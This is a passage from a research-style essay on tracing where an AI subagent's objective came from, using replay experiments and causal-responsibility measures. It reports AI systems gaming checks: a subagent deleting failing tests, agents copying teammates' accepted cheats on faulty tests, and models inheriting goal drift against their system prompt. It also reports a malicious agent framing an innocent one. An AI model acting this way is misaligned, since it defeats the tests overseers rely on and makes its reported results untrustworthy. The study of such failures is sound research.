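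They tested the definitions on a card game in which two agents team up against two opponents, with 50 games for each of five deck sizes. With six cards per player, the two agents take 12 actions in a game. In most games, at least two of these actions failed the eligibility requirement but still counted as parts of causes under the 2015 definition, and at least three did under the but-for test. The largest total change in the two agents' degrees from correcting such errors in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. These maximums don't show the size of a typical correction.

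In one of their examples, which is perhaps more worrying, a game ended 0–0 although the agents could have won in many ways, and the search found 19 combinations of cause and contingency. As the measures took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. Two investigators could therefore agree on everything that would have happened and still hold different agents mainly responsible, because they weighted the combinations differently.

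The players followed simple rules, and the calculation assumed that the policies and the random noise were known. Neither holds for a language-model subagent.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the effect of one changed action on the outcome into the part that passes through agents' later decisions and the part that passes through the environment. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents. In one experiment, a language model planned for two actors that carried objects around a grid. One actor picked up a pink object on the planner's instruction. Making the actor pick up a green object instead changed the total reward by the same amount as making the planner ask for the green one.

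The breakdown was different, though. The changed instruction had its whole effect through the actor's response, because the planner cannot move anything itself, while the changed pickup had some of its effect directly through the environment. Likewise, an instruction to remove tests and a subagent's removal of them may have equal effects on the repository, even though the instruction works only through the subagent's actions.

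### What the agent knew

None of these numbers depends on whether an agent could have foreseen the outcome. Chockler and Halpern add this with a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted:

```
degree of blame = sum, over the situations the agent thinks possible, of
                  probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it
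```

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which one is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have degree 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

Now suppose the payments message leads to removal only if the guide permits it, and the orchestrator hasn't read the guide. If the orchestrator assigns a 10% probability to the guide permitting removal, its degree of blame for sending the message is 0.1, although the message's degree of responsibility in the actual run is still 1.

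Ignorance should not always be an excuse. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient dies, but the degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked, which would make the degree high. Similarly, if the orchestrator should have read the guide before delegating, its degree of blame rises from 0.1 to 1. The formula works with either the agent's actual beliefs or the beliefs it should have had, but doesn't specify which to use.

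The expected degree of responsibility changes again when it is calculated from beliefs held after the event. For the message that raises the chance of the objective from 0.2 to 0.7, assuming it never prevents the objective, the expected degree of responsibility is 0.5 before the run and 5/7 once the subagent has pursued the objective. Chockler and Halpern do the same calculation for a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. After the neighbour catches a cold, the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3.

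Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) suggest applying the knowledge condition to parts of an effect. In a simulated hospital case, a clinician accepts an AI system's recommendation and the treatment fails. Overriding the recommendation would have given an 82% chance of success, partly through its direct effect on the patient and partly through how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. If the clinician could not have predicted the AI's later responses, they would bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. An orchestrator that can't predict its subagents' responses could get a similar reduction in blame.

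However, it is unclear what probabilities an orchestrator assigns to anything. An investigator could ask it, but the answer would be another model output. The texts in its context are firmer evidence of what information was available to it.

### The faithful copy

Suppose the user writes "remove the failing payments tests", the orchestrator passes this on word for word, and the subagent removes the tests. If either the user or the orchestrator had sent a different instruction, the tests would have survived. Both therefore have degree of responsibility 1, even though the orchestrator only copied the user's instruction. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

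The Shapley value doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on how the players are defined. If the players are the two texts, and an investigator can insert the orchestrator's copy of the request even when the user never wrote the original, the copy alone is enough to give the agent the objective and the original alone isn't. The copy then gets 1 and the original gets 0. If the players are instead the user's act of asking and the orchestrator's act of copying, neither is enough without the other, and each gets 1/2.

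An attacker can exploit the fact that a message can be decisive without its sender being at fault. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a malicious agent that issues a harmful command whenever a certain message from an innocent agent is present, and behaves well otherwise. This makes the innocent message a real but-for cause of the harm. The innocent agent's degree of responsibility was 1 in all 600 simulated incidents with attacks of this general type.

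The degree of blame works well for the innocent agent, which had no reason to expect the harm. It is less useful when an orchestrator faithfully copies a user's instruction to a subagent. The orchestrator read the instruction and could tell what the subagent would do with it, so its degree of blame is as high as the user's. Knowledge distinguishes the messenger from whoever wrote the message only when the messenger doesn't know what it says.

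Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, but the orchestrator may have had no permitted alternative to passing the request on. Their account also omits authority. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, in theories of how people assign responsibility, a relation of command and obedience can change both responsibility and blame, while justifications can reduce blame without removing responsibility. Among AI agents, it may be hard to tell where authority lies. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its subagents' reasoning, while a subagent controls what happens but lacks the wider context. Both could therefore have a low degree of blame for something they did together.

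Du and Chen's system calculates degrees of responsibility for recorded messages and marks an agent that only relays others' content as a "conduit". It finds an agent culpable only if the agent helped cause the outcome and broke a duty registered in advance. It never found the innocent agent in the attacks culpable. An orchestrator that copied a destructive request would be culpable if it had a registered duty to question such requests, but not if its duty was to pass on the user's words exactly.

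They tested this on failures by teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Their system's error in assigning responsibility was 0.170 when it included duties and 0.408 when it used causation alone, while a Shapley method's error was 0.223. The comparison favours their system because the correct answers were degrees of responsibility adjusted for duties. The Shapley method still did better with the smallest model.

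The system also relies on each message listing the earlier messages that the agent acted on. Du and Chen treat this list as an admission by the message's author. A language model generates the list like any other output, so it could omit the text that influenced the model most. The list also misses influence from outside the recorded messages, which would include the guide's influence unless someone had logged it.

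When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. To judge whether its orchestrator was at fault for a copied instruction, a company therefore has to decide, preferably before anything goes wrong, what an orchestrator should do with one.

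## Experiments that change an agent's history and run it again

Whether a text was an actual cause of a subagent's objective depends on what the subagent would have done with a different context. An investigator can test this by replay: restoring the run to an earlier point and continuing it, with or without a change. Replay takes many runs and some engineering, so people more often give the trace to a language model, called a judge, and ask it which step or message caused the problem.

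### What a judge can find out from a transcript

Suppose the payments subagent reads the guide's line about flaky tests, writes "these tests look flaky", and removes them. The line may have given the subagent the idea, or the subagent may have been going to remove the tests anyway and used the line as a justification. The transcript would be the same in both cases, so even a perfect reader could not tell which had happened from the transcript alone. A judge might know that models of this kind usually follow such lines, but only from other runs.

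Counting cases across many transcripts does not solve the problem either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of 24,000 agent runs, most of them containing an attack, to see how the attacks that led to unsafe actions had reached the agent. Replies from outside services had carried 84.9% of them, but the builders of the collection had put the attack in a service reply in 84.6% of the labelled cases. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio of 1.15 for service replies against local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. So the data don't show that either route was more dangerous.

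Researchers usually define the error a judge should find in terms of cause. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a decisive error if replacing the agent's action there with a correct one, and re-running from that point, turns the failure into a success. The root cause is the earliest such step. A judge that only reads the log has to predict the result of the re-run without running it.

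Judges were poor at identifying which agent and step caused a failure when *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first measured this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of the dataset's short logs, which average 9 steps. On the longer logs, which average 29 steps, the best result was 39.3%, from Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages match 33 of 63 logs and 11 of 28, so the test sets were evidently small.

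*Who&When Pro*, a successor dataset from July 2026, takes its labels from actual runs. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error, and lets the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's single-agent cases as nearly saturated and uses 1,750 multi-agent cases instead.

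However, a high score on these cases may not require causal judgement. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one agent system in *Who&When Pro*. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A simple word-counting classifier found it in all 311, even though it read each step separately and so could not compare it with the rest of the run. The injection also left a trace in 310 of the runs, where the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. They scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when extra reasoning appeared after the faulty step.

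### Checking the judges by replay

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested judges' answers against re-runs. Their main agent was an open-weight model fixing real software bugs. They took 47 of its failed runs, restored the agent at many points in each, and let it continue from each point at least 8 times. The share of continuations that fix the bug estimates the chance of success from that point. A step that causes the run to fail should lower that chance.

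In one run, the agent's sixth step was a file search that did not itself look like a mistake but turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the code. Of the continuations started before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it.

Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, then read the failed transcripts and marked the first mistake. For 66% of their labels, the measured chance of success did not drop at the marked step. The judges named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. Both GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

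The figure of 7 in 188 somewhat exaggerates the judges' weakness. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chances declined over many steps, so there was no single step to find. When Shen, Tang and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact step only 28% of the time. Most labelled steps also had just 16 continuations on each side, too few to detect a small drop. But the judges' labels were still not useful in practice. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it at a step a judge had labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

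One kind of replay takes less computation because it does not run the agent again. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies it to airline and retail tasks that a benchmark scores by the final state of a database. It defines the decisive step as the agent's earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. That step marks when the task became impossible to rescue, but the agent may have been certain to fail long before then. In the payments case, the method would find no such step, because anyone can restore a deleted test from the repository's history.

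### Five interventions and the point of commitment

These experiments try to find where a run went wrong, but the same method can measure any outcome, including whether a subagent removes tests. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model in which each step has a context, an action and a tool result. It changes something at one step, then lets the agent make all later decisions again.

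| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, except that the model decides again from the same context | The subagent chooses again what to do about the failing tests |
| Action | A chosen action replaces the model's own | The subagent opens the payments code instead of deleting a test |
| Observation | A different tool result replaces the real one | The test report shows the same test failing five times in a row |
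| Context | Someone edits the history the model reads | The guide no longer has its line about flaky tests |
| Policy | Another model takes over from this step | A different model receives the same context |

Since the model is random, each intervention needs many runs, and the result is a distribution of outcomes.

Resampling looks like a simple way to find the step that mattered, but it has a complication. Suppose the subagent makes three decisions. It chooses which file to open first, then whether to remove or repair the tests, then which command to delete them with. Suppose also that it chooses removal 30% of the time whatever file it opened, and that it chose removal in the recorded run. Resampling gives these results:

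```
Decide again from "remove or repair":   30% of runs remove the tests
Decide again from "which file":         30% of runs remove the tests
Decide again from "which command":     100% of runs remove the tests
```

Resampling the choice of file reduces removals as much as resampling the decision about the tests, even though the choice of file had no influence. This is because restarting the run at the file choice also resamples the later choice between removal and repair. The measured effect of an early step therefore includes the effects of all the random choices after it.

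Shah's point-of-commitment rule picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the choice between removal and repair, because deciding again after it no longer saves the tests.

The rule works well when a single step settles the outcome. Otherwise, the step it picks can depend on the number of re-runs. If the subagent reconsiders at the delete command 2% of the time, 20 re-runs will probably not show a reliable effect there, but 2,000 will, and the rule will pick that command. It is better to report the effect at every step along with the step the rule picks.

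The rule also picks only one step when two were needed. For this case, Causal Agent Replay estimates each step's Shapley value. Shah tested this on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step about 0. The shares summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled (1 − 0.3² = 0.91), so the exact share for each is 0.455. Resampling one step at a time instead gives an effect of 0.91 for the earlier step, because the later step is then resampled too, and 0.70 for the later one. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the correct total.

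All of this validation used synthetic models with a known answer. That is a sensible first test, but passing it does not show that the method works on a real agent with a long context. The demonstrations also used imitation tools with no effects outside the test.

Resampling helps trace an objective's origin mainly by showing when the subagent committed to it. It leaves every text in the context unchanged, so it cannot show which texts influenced the objective. Finding that out requires editing the context.

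### Four ways to change a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's action to something in its history should support the claim with an experiment of this kind. The experimenter freezes the agent mid-run, changes only the part of the history said to have caused the action, and lets the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change.

| Change | What the experimenter does | In the payments case |
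|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Repairs errors in the record, or substitutes a correct one | Corrects the subagent's note that a test had passed once |
| Provenance swap | Keeps the text and changes who it appears to come from | Moves the guide's line into the orchestrator's message |
| Placebo history | Substitutes inert or idealised text of the same length | Replaces the guide's line with one about code formatting |
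| Counterfactual injection | Adds an error, an outdated value or a summary that was never there | Adds a false report that a test is flaky |

Placebos matter because deleting a line also shortens the context and shifts everything after it. If a line about formatting leads to as many removals as the original line, the original's content probably didn't cause them.

Changing an agent's history can have large effects on its behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models played 80 rounds of a social dilemma, a game where cooperation benefits the group but each player is tempted to defect. Replacing most of the history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%, while weaker models showed smaller increases.

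An agent's behavior depends on its surroundings as well as its history. In *ChainSWE*, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also discuss, coding agents fixed a series of bugs in one repository. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt began from a correct repository, and 36.5% when it began from the repository their own earlier work had left. A healed history can therefore mislead an experimenter if the repository doesn't match it. Suppose the payments subagent has deleted a test, and an experimenter removes the deletion from its history without restoring the test. The history now shows that all the tests are present, but the subagent finds one missing. No real run would have produced this mismatch, so the subagent's next actions are weak evidence of what it would have done without the deletion. The experimenter should change the history and the repository together, or restart from before the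 deletion.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

Replay also assumes that the restored agent is in the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this assumption can fail even when every check on the saved state passes.

The researchers used a benchmark in which tool calls sometimes fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so that nothing else varied. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and confirmed with a digital fingerprint that the copies were identical to the saved state. In all 24 states, the five copies behaved identically to one another. But they diverged from the uninterrupted run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Runs with unrelated random numbers would have diverged in roughly 11 and 20 states, respectively.

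The snapshot did not include the program's position in its stream of random numbers, so each restored copy continued from a different place in that stream than the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored this position, all 24 states matched at both failure rates.

A test that only compared the copies with each other would have missed the fault, because they all had it. Comparing only final scores would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call and ended with the same score every time. Nobody has measured whether a mismatch like this changes what a language model does, but a tool that fails at a different moment could easily lead an agent to take different actions.

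They therefore want every replay study to report a replay certificate, meaning a measured rate at which restored runs agree with an unedited reference run. The kind of agreement needed depends on the claim. If a study claims to show what this particular subagent would have done with the same random draws, the restored run must match the original step by step. For a claim about how often subagents in its position remove tests, restored and original runs need only have the same distribution of outcomes, within a margin fixed in advance. They found no study of agents that reported the certificate its claim needed. Shah's tool comes close because it is designed to report how often replayed actions match, but the paper gives no figure.

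Matching a rerun to the original step by step may be impossible when the model runs on someone else's servers. Shah explains that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting that always takes the most likely token, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and the outputs differed in all four comparable pairs. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a small sample, and a proxy between them and the model may have discarded the seed. Still, anyone studying a hosted subagent should plan to compare how often outcomes occur across many runs.

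### The same words from a different source

A provenance swap tests the effect of the source a log records for each message, which people tend to treat as mere bookkeeping. Chat models read their context as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They kept only the tasks on which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning, and in some conditions also showed it the same claim again, byte for byte, as a message from the user, a tool result or a note in the system's memory.

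On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it in 93.3% of cases when it also appeared as a user message. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and task had at least one significant increase in the flagging rate, and these increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

Showing the claim again also draws attention to it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Wrapping it in neutral tags with no source raised the rate from 16.7% to 40%, and marking it as system memory raised it to 70%. On these figures, a little over half of the increase came from the source label and the rest from setting the claim apart.

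Relabelling made models more likely to say that the claim was wrong, but it didn't reliably improve their final answers, because they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Each combination had only 30 tasks, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Relabelling also can't make a model flag more errors if it already flags all of them.

Even so, the source label clearly changed what models did with identical words, and the effect could run in either direction. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when it was presented as the model's own reasoning, but almost never when it was attributed to an outside source. The model adopted claims from memory 3.3% of the time, but 70% of the time when one added sentence told it to treat the memory as true.

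The recorded source of a text may itself have influenced the payments subagent. "Contributors may remove flaky tests" could affect the subagent differently depending on whether it appears in a guide, the orchestrator's message or the subagent's own notes. An experimenter who moves the line from the guide to the message keeps the information the same but changes a possible cause.

### Scoring text without running the agent

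Context-attribution methods such as *ContextCite* score each text by its effect on the probability of the model's original response. They avoid most of the difficulties of replay, such as side effects and inaccurate snapshots, because they don't restart the environment or run any tools.

But these methods measure the probability of particular words. Suppose the subagent wrote "the guide allows me to remove these tests". That sentence would be very unlikely without the guide's line, so the line gets a high score. Even without the line, though, the subagent might have removed the tests and given another reason. In that case, the score identifies the source of the sentence, but the objective may have come from somewhere else.

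They can also miss influence that passes through earlier steps. By the time the subagent types the delete command, its context contains its own conclusion that the tests are flaky. Removing the guide's line at that point hardly changes the probability of the command, because the conclusion remains even if the line led to it. Replaying the subagent's run from the start without the line would reveal this influence, since the subagent would have to reach its conclusion again.

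Finally, a score covers only the response that was actually given. Without the line, a subagent might have run the tests again, seen a different result and repaired the code, but a score for the original response can't show this. Context attribution is therefore most useful as a first pass. In a context of forty texts, it can suggest which five are worth testing by replay, provided someone applies it to the early steps as well as the last one.

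### A test for the payments subagent

A team could investigate where the payments subagent's objective came from as follows. The results in this example are invented.

Before running anything, the team decides how to measure the objective. It copies the repository and adds the two tests that distinguish the possible objectives, one that always fails and one that is flaky but passes today. The subagent counts as pursuing the shortest route to a passing test run if it removes or disables the failing test and leaves the flaky one alone. A program can check this by comparing the repository before and after the run, and it should also catch tests that still exist but no longer check anything. Shah recommends rules like this over a judge, whose errors would add noise.

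The team does every rerun in a sealed copy of the system, because otherwise a subagent that can push code or send messages would do so for real hundreds of times. Imitation services prevent this, but the subagent may act differently if their responses differ from those of the real services. The team can reduce this risk by recording real responses and replaying them when the subagent makes the same requests.

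Each run starts when the subagent starts, so the subagent reasons from the altered texts and never reads an old conclusion based on a removed line. The team first runs the unaltered version and compares the results with what happened that evening. If the recorded subagent removed the tests but only 1 re-run in 100 does, either the recorded run was very unusual or the restored system is missing something, and the team should find out which before going on.

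It then prepares an alternative for each of three texts:

- The orchestrator's message becomes "look into the failing payments tests".
- A line about code formatting replaces the guide's line about flaky tests.
- A line of similar length about something harmless replaces the cost rule.

Three texts give eight versions of the context, counting the original. The team runs each version 100 times, with the runs in random order, so that a change in the provider's service during the week does not affect one version more than another.

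| Texts altered | Runs pursuing the objective, out of 100 (invented) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 52–71% |
| Message | 55 | 45–64% |
| Guide | 58 | 48–67% |
| Cost rule | 60 | 50–69% |
| Message and guide | 14 | 9–22% |
| Message and cost rule | 52 | 42–62% |
| Guide and cost rule | 55 | 45–64% |
| All three | 12 | 7–20% |

Altering the message and the guide together lowers the rate by 48 points (interval 36 to 60), whereas the largest effect of altering a single text is 7 points (interval −7 to 21). The team would have concluded that none of the texts mattered much if it had altered only one at a time. The message and the guide were each a backup for the other, and the but-for test fails in such cases. The cost rule might have a small effect, but 100 runs are too few to detect it. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% reliability would take nearly 400 runs of each version.

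The 12 runs in the last row are the remainder that none of the three texts explains.

These results depend on the alternatives the team chose. A message that told the subagent to keep every test might have prevented nearly all the removals on its own. The user's deadline is not in the table because the subagent never read it. To test the deadline's effect, the team would have to restart the orchestrator with and without the deadline, collect the messages the orchestrator writes, and give each one to a new subagent.

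The table gives rates, but the team wanted to know about one run. By the earlier arithmetic for rates, at least 48 of every 62 subagents that pursue the objective with the original texts would not have done so without the message and the guide's line. The chance that the two together were necessary on that evening is therefore at least 77%, before allowing for sampling error. A step-by-step replay with the original random draws could in principle give a definite answer, but only if the team runs the model on its own servers and saved the state of the random stream during the run.

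These experiments take a lot of computation, but not a prohibitive amount. The example takes 800 runs, and Shen, Tang and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for each failed run they studied. They had to leave out about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay, because those runs printed something different the second time. If the runs that can't be replayed faithfully are also the ones in which agents behave most strangely, such studies will miss the cases people most want explained.

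## Whether an objective shaped by several sources has one origin

In the invented replay experiment, 12 of 100 payments subagents still pursued the objective after the team altered the orchestrator's message, the guide and the cost rule. The model's dispositions are an obvious possible cause in those runs, along with chance and the rest of the context. Dispositions also matter in the other runs, because a text can influence a subagent only if the model's weights make it respond to that text. Two groups of experiments from 2026 compared how different models respond to the same history, including work another agent left behind.

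### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put language models in charge of a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt told each model to maximise profit. For 30 steps, stakeholders' messages and news items pressed it to protect the environment instead, and no stock served both aims. Drift at each step was

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit stocks − money in environmental stocks) / total budget

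For an agent that has invested its whole budget, this is simply the share it holds in environmental stocks.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, drifted under this pressure. The others, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed about zero drift throughout. Menon and colleagues then gave these models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each continue it for 10 steps. The system prompt still called for profit.

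Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

Some of the measured drift may reflect inertia or an unclear budget rule rather than a change of objective. In a variant where the goal switched partway through, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones they had inherited, which counts as drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. But neither explanation fits Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash very well, because they moved further in the wrong direction after taking over.

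A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Every model had the same kind of history and new instruction, and which of the two prevailed depended on the model.

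Whether a model put the system prompt above a user's conflicting request did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in 100% of runs and also resisted drift. Qwen3-235B came next on that test but was among the most prone to drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, but they switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. Drift also depended on the setting. When agents had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure.

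The stock-trading takeover used one recorded GPT-4o-mini run, so a different bad run might have affected the models differently. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested newer models in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially for the test's inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

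Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file containing its teammates' earlier code. The system labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those cheats came from live teammates, so part of the gap could reflect problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid dealt with this by planting the cheats:

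| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, whether it worked alone or could see a cheat that had been accepted. It reported a faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

With no cheat in the file, lone Luna agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%), mostly because of one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, agents with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence neither asked for cheating nor allowed it. Honest work could have a similar effect. Agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, versus 0% with an empty file. A text can therefore help produce an objective that it doesn't mention and that its author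 avoided.

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread: an accepted cheat may act as permission, and it may supply a working method. Copying of the same cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, so a method can be enough without approval.

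The effect also lasted beyond the first problem. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. The second problem's file was empty for both groups, so anyone who searched only the messages about that problem would find nothing to explain the difference. When a fresh agent took over with just the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so the influence evidently came mostly from the earlier conversation.

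How much the agents cheated also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

All of Luna's agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, so the context explains the difference between 7% and 94%. The model explains the difference between Luna and Opus 5.5 when the accepted cheat was visible. Neither the context nor the model was therefore the sole origin of the cheating. Models also don't have a fixed ranking by their tendency to copy. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

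### Dividing an effect between causes that interact

The case against looking for a single origin has three steps:

1. To name one thing as the source of an objective, an investigator has to separate its contribution from all the others.
2. Where causes interact, no division of the effect among them is uniquely correct.
3. An agent's weights, its instructions and the rest of its context interact.

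The step about interaction comes from an argument in biology about genes and environments. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin separates two tasks that people often confuse. The first is to find out which of two alternative causes was at work, such as whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary genes and the environment. The second is to divide an effect among causes that produced it together. Finding out whether a subagent took its objective from the message or the guide, when only one of them supplied it, is an example of the first task. Asking how much of an objective came from the model and how much from the prompt is an example of the second.

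Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to lay bricks with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be a senseless way to measure who contributed more. Lewontin holds that when causes interact in this way, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of one event.

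Causal responsibility can be divided among sources in some cases. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, reprinted from 1988), Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This can be answered because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add up. A deadline, by contrast, has no separate effect that an investigator could add to the effect of a cost rule.

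Suppose a team restarts the whole payments system many times, orchestrator included, with and without the user's deadline and the operator's cost rule. The chance that the subagent removes the tests might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No cost rule | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No deadline** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Deadline** | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Together the two texts raise the chance by 0.80. The deadline adds 0.05 if we add it first and 0.75 if we add it to a system that already has the cost rule. The same is true of the cost rule. There are several ways to divide the 0.80:

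```
Deadline first:          deadline 0.05, cost rule 0.75
Cost rule first:         deadline 0.75, cost rule 0.05
Average of both orders:  deadline 0.40, cost rule 0.40
Separate interaction:    deadline 0.05, cost rule 0.05, combination 0.70
```

The average is the Shapley value, which has the advantage of treating the two texts alike. But it gives the two orders equal weight only by convention, and the 0.40 assigned to the deadline is a product of this averaging that can't be observed in any run of the system.

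The order recorded in the log is real, but it doesn't justify crediting the deadline with the 0.75. The cost rule was in the system prompt before the user mentioned a deadline, so the deadline gets the 0.75 only if the credit goes to whichever text came last. If the software had loaded the cost rule last and every chance in the table had stayed the same, the 0.75 would go to the cost rule instead, although neither text would have any more effect than before.

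In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees prefer another convention, a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which measures voting power. For each cause, the index counts the combinations of the other causes to which adding that cause would change the result, then scales the counts to sum to one. It divides credit in the same proportions as the Shapley value when there are two causes, but the two can differ when there are three. For example, if the result requires the message and at least one of the guide and the cost rule, the message makes the difference in three of the four combinations of the other two texts, and the guide and the cost rule each do in one of four. The scaled index gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, while the Shapley value gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

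Vaid's experiments contain a real interaction of the opposite kind. The table combines two experiments on Luna. Their conditions differed in some other ways, so the comparison is rough.

| | No cheat in the file | Accepted cheat in the file |
|---|---|---|
| **No sentence about acceptance** | 6% | 81% |
| **Sentence about acceptance** | 44% | 96% |

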